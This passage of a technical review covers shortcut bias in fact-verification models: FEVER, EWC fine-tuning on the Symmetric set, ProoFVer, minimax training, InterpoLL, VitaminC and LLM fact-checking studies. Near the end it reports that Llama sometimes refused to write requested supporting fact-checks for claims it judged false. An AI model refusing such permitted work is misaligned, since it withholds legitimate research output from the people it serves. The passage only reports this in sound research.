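Merging did not measurably reduce accuracy on FEVER, but it raised BERT's Symmetric accuracy by only 4.5 points, compared with 10.3 for EWC. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the smaller gain to dilution, since the 700 pairs make up only about half a percent of the merged data.

Dilution mattered much less for RoBERTa. Merging raised its Symmetric accuracy to 87.03% and left its FEVER accuracy at 88.11%. EWC scored 2.6 points higher than merging on Symmetric pairs (89.63%) but 3.0 points lower on FEVER (85.12%). Thorne and Vlachos note in the first version that the difference on Symmetric pairs was not significant (p = 0.06). Merged RoBERTa models varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Merging looks like the better choice for someone training RoBERTa from scratch, while fine-tuning keeps its advantage for models that already exist.

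The experiment leaves out an obvious compromise, which is to fine-tune on the 700 pairs mixed with a few thousand ordinary FEVER examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that forgetting does not occur when a network trains on old and new data together, and they designed EWC for cases where keeping the old data is impractical. But Thorne and Vlachos had the old data and drew 2,000 examples from it for every Fisher estimate. They could have trained on those examples directly, and without that comparison it isn't clear that EWC is the best way to use them.

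### The missing label

The Symmetric set has no Not Enough Info pairs, so fine-tuning gives the model hundreds of examples in which that answer is wrong. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the forgetting to this change in the mix of labels. If they are right, the model may still distinguish Supported from Refuted almost as well as before, but predict Not Enough Info less often.

Neither the paper nor chapter 5 of Thorne's thesis breaks down accuracy by label after fine-tuning, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. FEVER's test labels are equally common, so a model that never answered Not Enough Info could score at most 66.7%. Every fine-tuned model scored above 70%, so all of them still used that label at least some of the time. But a 24-point fall in accuracy on Not Enough Info claims could account for BERT's entire eight-point drop. An earlier chapter of the thesis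 does report accuracy by label for a model before any fine-tuning. That model labelled 79% of Not Enough Info claims correctly when they came with sentences from related pages, compared with 95% of Supported claims and 86% of Refuted ones.

The missing label could also inflate the gains. Thorne and Vlachos kept all three answers available when they scored the Symmetric pairs, so an untreated model that answered Not Enough Info was always wrong. Fine-tuning can remove that error without improving how well the model reads the evidence. The error was rare on ordinary claims (between 1% and 3% in the thesis's breakdown), but it might be more common when the evidence contradicts well-known facts. Scoring the same models with only two answers allowed would show how much of the gain comes from removing this error.

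### What the model learned from the pairs

Schuster and colleagues built the fine-tuning pairs and the test pairs in the same way, so the gain shows that a model can learn to handle such pairs from about 700 examples. The gain is weaker evidence that the model would respond correctly to a real change in Wikipedia.

The set's balanced labels rule out shortcuts based on single phrases, so the model must have improved at comparing the claim with the evidence. But it could be doing so by counting shared words, as Thorne and Vlachos suspected of FEVER models in 2019. If supporting evidence repeats more of the claim's words than refuting evidence does, that shortcut would work on both halves of the set. Testing this would require pairs from a different source.

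### The trade-off between the two accuracies

The main table compares only one setting of each method. A stronger penalty would preserve more accuracy on FEVER but lower accuracy on Symmetric pairs, so Thorne and Vlachos also varied the settings and plotted both accuracies. They drew each method's Pareto frontier, which consists of the settings that no other setting of that method beats on both tests. The frontier was better with EWC for BERT and ESIM, which lost less accuracy on FEVER for the same gain on Symmetric pairs.

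This is better evidence for EWC than the table, because it doesn't depend on the choice of a single setting. The comparison still favours EWC somewhat, because the search covered 30 combinations of learning rate and λ for EWC but only three learning rates for plain fine-tuning, which gave EWC more chances of a good result. Stopping plain fine-tuning early can also limit forgetting and takes little computation, but the settings listed for the plots don't include it.

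Thorne and Vlachos then fine-tuned models that had already been debiased using a claim-only model. They started from BERT trained with product of experts and ESIM trained with debiased focal loss. These pairings reflect how unreliable the debiasing methods were in their experiments. Thorne reports that some settings of focal loss prevented BERT from learning the task, and that no setting of product of experts improved ESIM's accuracy on Symmetric pairs.

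Adding fine-tuning with EWC gave a better trade-off than either of those methods alone and again beat plain fine-tuning. The improvement suggests that training against a claim-only model leaves some of the bias in place. The combination also has the requirements of both approaches.

### Antonyms and numbers

To test EWC outside fact verification, Thorne and Vlachos used two of the challenge sets that Liu, Schwartz and Smith had used for inoculation. One replaces words with their antonyms, and the other requires reasoning about numbers. The models had been trained on MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset drawn from several kinds of writing. The published paper covers only ESIM, while the first version and the thesis also include decomposable attention (DA), a simpler network that compares the words of the two sentences. The table gives the first version's figures, and those for the antonym test are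 from the stronger of two EWC penalties.

| Model and challenge | MultiNLI, untreated | Challenge, plain | MultiNLI, plain | Challenge, EWC | MultiNLI, EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA, antonyms | 71.6% | Near 100% | 33.7% | 93.0% | 66.2% |
| ESIM, antonyms | 77.9% | Near 100% | 43.6% | 98.5% | 68.6% |
| DA, numbers | 71.6% | 82.15% | 58.2% | 70.5% | 68.5% |
| ESIM, numbers | 77.9% | 85.2% | 75.4% | 80.6% | 76.8% |

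Every example in the antonym set is labeled "contradiction". With plain fine-tuning, DA learned to predict that label for almost everything, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell to chance. EWC prevented most of this damage. With a weaker penalty, both models scored above 99% on antonyms, but MultiNLI accuracy fell to 54.4% for DA and 60.2% for ESIM.

Thorne and Vlachos suggest in the first version that EWC keeps models from learning only the majority label. The MultiNLI scores show that the models still used other labels. The scores don't show that the models learned anything about antonyms, because a model that always answered "contradiction" to sentences resembling the challenge set would also get a perfect score. The antonym test is therefore good evidence that EWC limits forgetting when the labels change, but it isn't evidence that inoculation taught the intended skill.

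The numerical results have a similar weakness. A simple rule that exploits the set's known shortcut, the phrases "less than" and "more than", scores 82.05%, almost the same as DA after plain fine-tuning. With EWC, DA scored 70.5% on the challenge and kept ten more points on MultiNLI. The penalty may have stopped DA from fully learning the shortcut, in which case the lower challenge score isn't a real loss. ESIM had lost little on MultiNLI under plain fine-tuning, and EWC preserved 1.4 points there while lowering its challenge score by 4.6.

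### Better estimates of importance

EWC protects the right parameters only if the Fisher estimate identifies them. Van de Ven compared several common estimates in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025). The exact method averages over every label the model could give, weighted by the model's probabilities. Thorne and Vlachos used the "empirical" Fisher, which is calculated from the correct label alone. On a series of five image-classification tasks, accuracy was 84.91% with the exact method, 83.28% with the empirical one and 69.53% without EWC.

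The exact method still reached 84.57% when van de Ven computed it from only 500 examples. It would require little computation for FEVER, where each example has three possible labels. The best value of λ also varied by orders of magnitude between estimates, so anyone who reuses Thorne and Vlachos's method with a different estimate can't assume their value of 10⁷ will work.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, find that EWC assigns too little importance to the parameters behind the model's most confident correct answers. EWC estimates importance from squared slopes, and in the network's final layer the slope for the correct label is proportional to the model's probability minus one. The square of that difference is 0.01 when the probability is 0.9, but only 0.000001 when it is 0.999. Their correction reverses the sign of the model's scores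 before turning them into probabilities, but only while estimating importance. By the end of a series of four tasks that combine images and text, accuracy on a visual version of NLI had fallen from about 75% to 41.84% with ordinary EWC and to 50.86% with the correction.

The large λ in the FEVER experiments fits this diagnosis. If the Fisher values accurately measured the curvature of the loss, a λ of 1 would make the penalty roughly equal to the rise in the average FEVER loss. A λ of ten million suggests that the Fisher estimates were far too small. Tuning λ corrects the overall size of the estimates but not errors in how they rank the parameters.

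A small share of mislabeled examples can distort that ranking. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, trained a small network on data with 5% of the labels deliberately flipped. The flipped examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher, and about 5% after a correction that removes the effect of each example's error size. A sample of 2,000 examples would contain about 35 wrong labels at the error rate FEVER's builders found.

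Better estimates don't always produce better results, however. Wiest's correction added 2.00 points on an image benchmark but made no clear difference on TRACE, a benchmark of language tasks. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that a cruder estimate, taken from squared gradients that the training software already stores, worked slightly better than the usual Fisher on image tasks. Both estimates did much better than treating all parameters equally, which supports Thorne and Vlachos's preference for EWC over L2.

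None of these four works tests fact verification, and two features of the FEVER experiments could change the outcome there. Thorne and Vlachos re-estimated importance before every epoch. When the model starts to forget an example, its error on that example grows, and so does the example's influence on the next estimate. This may partly make up for how little weight the estimate gives to examples the model answers confidently.

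That neglect could even help with debiasing. Claims with strong cues such as "did not" are probably among those the model labels most confidently, so they add little to the Fisher estimate and leave the parameters that respond to those cues freer to change. A corrected estimate might preserve more accuracy on FEVER by also preserving some of the bias.

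## Later methods, data and tests, 2021–2026

EWC reduces forgetting, but inoculation still depends on hand-written examples that target a known bias. After 2021, some researchers changed the model or its training so that nobody had to write such examples. Others collected enough examples that mixing them into the original training data would not dilute them. Vlachos took part in several of these projects.

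### Verdicts from a written proof

In *ProoFVer*, Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) replaced the usual classifier with a model that writes a proof. The model, a fine-tuned version of the text generator BART, works through the claim from left to right. At each step it matches a phrase in the claim to a phrase in the evidence and labels the logical relation between them. A fixed set of rules then converts the sequence of relations into a verdict.

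If a book is described as a short story in the claim and a novel in the evidence, the model should mark the two phrases as mutually exclusive, and the rules return Refuted. In another example, the claim is that Prague Castle "feeds" over 1.8 million visitors a year, and the evidence is that it attracts them. The two verbs are unrelated, so the verdict is Not Enough Info.

FEVER contains no proofs, so Krishna and colleagues generated them automatically to train ProoFVer, using dictionaries, the Wikidata database and FEVER's own labels. They also used FEVER's annotation logs, which record how annotators altered each claim. Removing the logs lowered accuracy on FEVER from 80.23% to 58.29%. A classifier that predicted the alterations could replace most of the logs, but bringing accuracy back to 78.61% took 60,000 labelled examples. ProoFVer therefore avoids hand-written counterexamples only by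 relying on records that few other datasets have.

The group compared ProoFVer with two classifiers, KGAT, which connects the evidence sentences in a graph, and CorefBERT, which has extra training on which words refer to the same thing. The group then fine-tuned all three models on the development half of the later Symmetric set, with and without L2 regularisation, and tested them on the other half.

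| Model | Test data | Untreated | Fine-tuned | With L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | FEVER | 89.07% | 86.41% | 87.95% |
| | Symmetric | 81.70% | 85.88% | 83.37% |
| KGAT | FEVER | 86.02% | 76.67% | 79.93% |
| | Symmetric | 65.73% | 84.94% | 73.34% |
| CorefBERT | FEVER | 88.26% | 78.79% | 84.22% |
| | Symmetric | 68.49% | 85.45% | 77.37% |

ProoFVer's 13-point lead over CorefBERT in Symmetric accuracy before fine-tuning is large largely because CorefBERT is a weak baseline. In Thorne and Vlachos's experiments, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier scored 78.34% on the same 712 test pairs, 3.4 points below ProoFVer. After fine-tuning, all three models scored within a point of each other on Symmetric pairs. ProoFVer's more convincing advantage is that fine-tuning lowered its FEVER score by less than three points, compared with more than nine for the classifiers. Krishna and colleagues attribute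 the classifiers' losses to the absence of the Not Enough Info label from the fine-tuning data, and ProoFVer's smaller loss to its training to generate text.

The experiment is also a useful check on inoculation, although not a fully independent one, since Vlachos worked on both projects. It confirms that fine-tuning on about 700 pairs can sharply raise a classifier's Symmetric accuracy while greatly reducing its accuracy on FEVER. With L2, KGAT recovered 35% of its loss on FEVER but lost 60% of its gain on Symmetric pairs. The corresponding figures were 57% and 48% for CorefBERT, and 58% and 60% for ProoFVer. With EWC, BERT and RoBERTa had lost less than a fifth of their gains, which favours EWC over L2, but Krishna and colleagues did not run EWC on KGAT, CorefBERT or ProoFVer.

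A proof does not rule out claim-only bias. The rules depend only on the relations, but a neural network predicts those relations and could still predict "negation" because the claim contains a familiar phrase. Some of ProoFVer's mistakes have a different cause. It labelled the claim that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy" as Supported because it found two negations, which the rules cancelled out. A model relying on negative wording would probably have labelled the claim Refuted, which is correct.

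### Learning which examples to emphasise

Product of experts needs a claim-only model, so someone must first know that the claims are the problem. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, instead assumed that examples contradicting a shortcut are the ones a model finds hard. They trained two networks against each other. The "learner" is the BERT model that will make the predictions, and the "auxiliary" is a small network that decides how much each training example counts. Their shared objective is

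min over θ, max over φ of Σ g(x(i), y(i); φ) · loss(x(i), y(i); θ), summed over examples i

Here θ and φ are the parameters of the learner and the auxiliary, and g is the weight that the auxiliary gives to an example with text x(i) and label y(i). Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the learner normally for three epochs, so that it picks up the shortcuts.
2. For each new batch, have the auxiliary assign a weight to every example.
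3. Update the learner to reduce the weighted loss.
4. Update the auxiliary to increase the same weighted loss, then take the next batch.

The auxiliary can raise the total only by putting more weight on examples the learner gets wrong. After three epochs, a Supported claim containing "did not" is likely to be one of them. Korakakis and Vlachos scale the weights to average one in each batch and then add one to every weight, to stop the learner from forgetting the easy examples.

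Minimax training raised BERT's accuracy on the Symmetric set from 55.1% to 62.5% and lowered it on FEVER from 85.7% to 85.4%. When the researchers reversed the weights, so that the easiest examples counted most, Symmetric accuracy fell to 53.2%. This is good evidence that the auxiliary had given more weight to examples that work against the bias. Removing the added constant lowered FEVER accuracy by 3.7 points and did not improve Symmetric accuracy.

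Korakakis and Vlachos acknowledge that the auxiliary model may give too much weight to mislabelled examples, which are also hard to learn and so tend to have high loss.

### Blending easy and hard examples

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, keep the idea of hard examples but use them differently. Their method, InterpoLL, first trains a small model, TinyBERT, on the whole dataset. It treats examples that TinyBERT gets right as the "majority", which probably fit a shortcut, and those it gets wrong as the "minority". The main model then trains on both, with one change for each majority example:

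1. Pick a random minority example with the same label.
2. Draw a mixing ratio λ at random between 0 and 0.5.
3. Combine the vectors that the main model's encoder produces for the two texts: z = (1 − λ) · encoder(majority) + λ · encoder(minority).
4. Classify z and update the whole model from the resulting loss.

Suppose the majority example is a Refuted claim containing "did not", and the minority example is a Refuted claim without such a marker. The blended vector contains a weaker trace of "did not", so the classifier has to rely more on what the two examples share. On average, a quarter of each blend comes from the minority example. Minority examples themselves pass through unchanged.

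The team ran InterpoLL and nine other methods on BERT, five times each. The table shows a selection. GroupDRO, the strongest competitor, focuses training on whichever predefined group of examples the model performs worst on.

| Method | FEVER | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.4% | 55.9% |
| Product of experts | 86.5% | 61.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 87.1% | 62.4% |
| Minimax | 85.3% | 62.6% |
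| GroupDRO | 87.5% | 64.1% |
| InterpoLL | 87.8% | 68.7% |

InterpoLL gained 12.8 points on the Symmetric set and lost only 0.6 on FEVER. The comparison also helps settle an older disagreement about how well product of experts scores. The minimax paper listed it at 66.2%, a figure copied from earlier work and higher than minimax's own score. In the InterpoLL comparison it scored 61.9%, almost the same as the 61.7% that Utama and colleagues found in 2020, so 66.2% looks unusually favourable.

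InterpoLL's lead over minimax is less secure because it nearly disappears in larger models. The next table combines the two papers' Symmetric results.

| Model | Minimax: before and after | InterpoLL: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 55.1% → 62.5% | 55.9% → 68.7% |
| BERT-large | 60.1% → 69.2% | 65.2% → 69.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 67.6% → 73.6% | 68.1% → 74.5% |
| XLNet-large | 68.5% → 76.2% | 69.4% → 78.2% |

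With BERT-large, InterpoLL and minimax reach the same accuracy, but InterpoLL's gain is less than half of minimax's because the untreated model in its paper is five points more accurate. That gap is larger than many of the differences between debiasing methods.

Larger models score higher on the Symmetric set even without debiasing, but size alone has not solved the problem. T5-3B, with about three billion parameters, scored only 72.4% with standard training and 79.7% with InterpoLL.

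EWC is missing from the comparison. Its 85.11% for BERT was measured on the later version of the Symmetric set, while the comparison's 55.9% for standard training suggests the first version. EWC's score was also measured after fine-tuning on Symmetric pairs, which InterpoLL doesn't use in training.

Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could detect shortcuts from the models' internal vectors on MultiNLI. It detected negation with 95.1% accuracy after standard training, 96.3% after product of experts and 94.8% after InterpoLL. The debiasing methods therefore left this information in the vectors, and appear to change how much the model's predictions depend on it. This is arguably the right outcome, since a verifier must be able to detect "not" in a claim.

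### Contrasting evidence on a large scale

When 700 Symmetric pairs were merged into a larger training set, dilution limited what BERT learned from them. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) collected enough pairs to overcome this in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. Their dataset, VitaminC, has more than 400,000 pairs of claims and evidence, most of them based on real edits to Wikipedia.

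One edit raised the figure for total sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Annotators wrote one claim that only the old sentence supports (fewer than 5 million sold) and another that only the new sentence supports (more than 5 million). They did this, where possible, for each of 107,056 factual edits. They avoided copying exact phrases and figures so that a model couldn't identify supporting evidence just by counting shared words.

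As in the Symmetric set, a claim-only model can get at most one of each claim's two pairs right. The claim's wording could still help the model guess whether the unsupported pair is Refuted or Not Enough Info, since some edits don't allow an outright contradiction.

The table shows results for ALBERT-xlarge, a variant of BERT that shares parameters between layers. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims for which the model changed its verdict when given contrasting evidence.

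| Training data | FEVER | Symmetric | FEVER 2.0 attacks | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.47% | 87.08% | 72.58% | 64.59% |
| FEVER and MultiNLI | 96.81% | 89.75% | 69.97% | 70.44% |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 96.05% | 94.80% | 80.94% | 90.94% |
| VitaminC only | 75.99% | 94.80% | 82.51% | 89.57% |

Adding VitaminC to ALBERT's training data improved its results on every robustness test and lowered its FEVER score by only 0.42 points. Fine-tuning BERT or RoBERTa on Symmetric pairs lowered their FEVER scores far more, even with EWC. ALBERT starts with much higher scores than BERT on the Symmetric set, so their accuracies there are not comparable. Adding MultiNLI, which has no contrasting evidence, produced about a third of VitaminC's gain on Symmetric pairs, so some of that gain may come simply from having more data.

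The Symmetric result also makes VitaminC look slightly better than it is. About a third of the dataset consists of FEVER claims with rewritten evidence, which annotators produced in the same way as the Symmetric set. The gain of 8.36 points on the FEVER 2.0 attacks is stronger evidence, because those attacks took many different forms. ProoFVer later scored 82.79% on the same test, but only after fine-tuning on other claims from that competition.

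This robustness required a lot of human work. Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences for factual changes, and 70 native English speakers wrote and reviewed the claims.

### Claims from real questions

Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, took claims from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine, whereas VitaminC's annotators had to invent theirs. The dataset, an early version of AmbiFC, has about 11,000 claims. Annotators rewrote each question as a statement, keeping as many of the original words as possible, so "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild". They did not have to make true statements false, a step that had introduced many phrases such as "did not" into FEVER.

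A BERT model trained on the claims alone reached 62.2%, compared with 60.5% for a baseline that always gives the most common label. With only the labels Supported and Refuted, the model reached 71.7% and the baseline 68.6%. The table shows each gain as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

| Dataset | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 42% | 58% |
| AmbiFC | 4% | 10% |

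Part of the difference comes from how AmbiFC assigns labels. It pairs each claim with an average of five or six sections of a Wikipedia article and labels each section separately. Most sections are neutral, and which ones are neutral can't be predicted from the claim alone. The two-label result is less affected by this and still shows much less bias than in FEVER.

Real questions are often vague. A claim about the legal drinking age, for instance, can be right in Britain and wrong in the United States. Annotators agreed only modestly on what counted as evidence, and about 15% of claims had both supporting and refuting sections. A larger share of the remaining errors may therefore reflect ambiguity, which no debiasing method can remove.

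### A check on the Symmetric set

Most of these methods use the Symmetric set as a test. In July 2026, Konior and colleagues examined a version with 316 claims, each with one label. Only 22 contained an explicit negation word, and a detector for such words scored 0.543, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the paired claims differ in a name or date instead, as in "founded in 1971" and "founded in 1991".

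The original pairing was not available, so the group tried to match each claim to the most similar one with the opposite label. They found matches for 228 claims but not for the other 88. A simple claim-only classifier scored 0.601 on the unmatched claims, which suggests that some cues remain. This evidence is weak because chance could easily move the score by 0.06 with so few claims, and other similarity thresholds left from 24 to 148 claims unmatched.

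The result doesn't undermine the full Symmetric set, in which each of the 88 claims appears with both labels. If the claims had appeared with both labels in the data tested, each would have matched its own duplicate at any threshold. A copy that keeps only one label per claim loses the full set's protection against claim-only bias.

The same classifier scored 0.357 on the claims with partners. For most of these claims, the training data contained a near-duplicate with the opposite label. A score well below chance on such near-duplicates therefore results from how the researchers split the data.

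### Memory and wording in large language models

When a large language model judges a claim without evidence, it may be relying on memorized facts or on the claim's wording. Schuster and colleagues could separate the two in 2019 by training a classifier that started with random word vectors, but this is impossible with a model whose abilities come from pretraining.

AVeriTeC is a later dataset of real claims with evidence from the web, and it adds a label for conflicting evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to judge 500 AVeriTeC claims without any evidence, and compared its answers with those of a system that used the same model but searched for evidence.

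| Verdict | Llama alone | With evidence | Llama's verdicts that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 99 | 142 | 38 |
| Refuted | 133 | 334 | 108 |
| Not enough evidence | 235 | 12 | 8 |
| Conflicting evidence | 33 | 12 | 2 |

Llama gave no verdict on nearly half of the claims. When it did answer Supported or Refuted, it matched the evidence-based system 63% of the time. Agreement was 81% on Refuted claims, but the evidence-based system labelled 67% of all claims Refuted, so a random selection of claims would have matched about 67% of the time. These figures measure agreement between the two systems, not accuracy.

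The experiment doesn't show whether Llama used memory or the wording of the claims. Replacing the names in the claims with invented ones could test this. The model could no longer use memorized facts, so any remaining success would have to come from the wording.

Memory can also influence what evidence a system finds. In a second experiment, Bakke and Heggelund had Llama write imaginary fact-checks supporting or refuting each claim, which the system used as search queries. Llama sometimes refused to write supporting fact-checks for claims it judged false. The supporting and refuting queries retrieved substantially different evidence, but the final verdicts changed little.

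A stricter test is to give the model evidence that contradicts what it learned in training. VitaminC includes such cases, one of which pairs the true claim that a president honoured Tom Hanks with fictional evidence to the contrary. Schuster and colleagues tried several VitaminC claims on GPT-3 and found that it responded much less to changes in evidence than models trained on the dataset did. This was a small trial of a 2020 model, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

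In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) show that language models can fail even when given the right evidence. They tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. When they made the evidence easy to find, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. It had retrieved all the necessary evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself answered "not enough information", and in the other 18, automatic checks overturned its definite verdict.

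One of these errors involved the claim that Labor Day "is incapable of" honouring workers' contributions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". A checking rule found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Claim-only bias can't easily explain the model's error, since the claim's negative wording pointed to "refuted", the correct label.

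Pavlíček and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tian and colleagues in which web search improved a model's verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER claims. The model had plausibly memorized the relevant facts, because FEVER draws on popular Wikipedia articles that language models have probably seen in training. But FEVER's claims also contain the strongest known cues to the verdict in their wording, which would also reduce the benefit of searching.
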